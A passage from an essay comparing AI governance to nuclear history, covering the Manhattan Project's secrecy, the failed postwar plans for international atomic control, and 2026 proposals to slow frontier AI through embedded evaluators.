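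The objection is stronger against the security meaning, which assumes an enemy, than against the safety meaning, which doesn't. A method for keeping AI under control is more valuable to Americans if Chinese laboratories use it too, whereas a bomb design is less valuable once the enemy has it. A safety programme should therefore publish most of its results, and calling it a Manhattan Project makes that harder to explain. Publishing would not always be simple. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Each side had to expose more sensitive information when the technology was more complex, so sharing required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust.

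### The bomb as a warning

People who read the history as a warning usually treat Szilard as its hero, though his record is mixed. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. For more than five years, only one other physicist is known to have had the idea. After fission was discovered, several others worked it out before Szilard had recovered from a bad cold. He persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April 1939, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. That summer, Szilard helped to start the American programme by writing to Roosevelt with Einstein.

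Hatz cites a study in which Katja Grace judges that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success, though it made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to and probably helped bring about later censorship. Restraint was easiest when only Szilard had the idea. Anyone who wants to slow AI in 2026 has to restrain a large industry, so his early silence is a poor guide to how to do it.

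The race against Germany is more instructive. German leaders had decided against a large bomb programme by the summer of 1942, just as the American one was growing. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States spied so little on a programme whose existence was a main reason for their own. The Americans made no great effort to find out how far the Germans had got until after the Normandy landings. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, but his colleagues stayed.

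The scientists' fear was reasonable in 1939, when nobody could have known that Germany would give up on building a bomb. Their mistake was to continue without checking whether it had. The congressional commission of 2024 made a similar mistake when it recommended a race to AGI with very little evidence that China was racing. Heavy secrecy on both sides would make such mistakes more likely, because each government would know less about the other and would tend to assume the worst.

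#### The plans for international control

The postwar plans are the part of the history closest to what Hogarth wanted. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy and leave the safe parts to individual countries. Oppenheimer drafted most of the report. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he relied on denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of uranium so that nobody could use it in a bomb. The idea turned out to be misguided. Hogarth's Island similarly depends on a safety test that doesn't yet exist.

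Before presenting the plan to the United Nations that June, the financier Bernard Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to ban atomic weapons, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe think that mistrust and conflicting interests would probably have defeated any version of the plan.

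People who apply this failure to AI disagree about its lessons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, suggests that one powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency began after 1957. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but cites the arms limitation agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the 1970s as grounds for hope. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger* stresses that geopolitical fear prevailed over Oppenheimer's call to contain the weapon.

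The blog post's lesson seems the most practical, but AI is a harder case, partly because software is hard to monitor. Another reason, which Zaidi and Dafoe note, is that a country gains little from more warheads once it can retaliate after any attack, while nobody can see a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A government might therefore feel safe agreeing to limit its missiles but not feel safe agreeing to limit its AI.

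#### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* had described a race, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group did not think people could prevent superintelligence, but believed they could slow it down enough for the world to prepare. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared the same month. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

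Amodei has used nuclear comparisons to argue for export controls. His September proposals resemble the arms control that followed the Manhattan Project much more than the crash programme itself. The evaluators would do roughly what nuclear inspectors do, and they could see things that satellites can't. But companies would be admitting them voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave. A delay until 2040 would need much stronger enforcement, including in China, and negotiators in 1946 failed to agree on enforcement even after Hiroshima.

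The security and safety meanings may also conflict over embedded evaluators. Aschenbrenner wants as few people as possible to know how the best models work, and every outside evaluator is one more person who could leak that information. The government could vet and clear evaluators, as it does contractors at the weapons laboratories. But an evaluator who finds something alarming must also be free to tell Congress and the public, which Groves would never have allowed.
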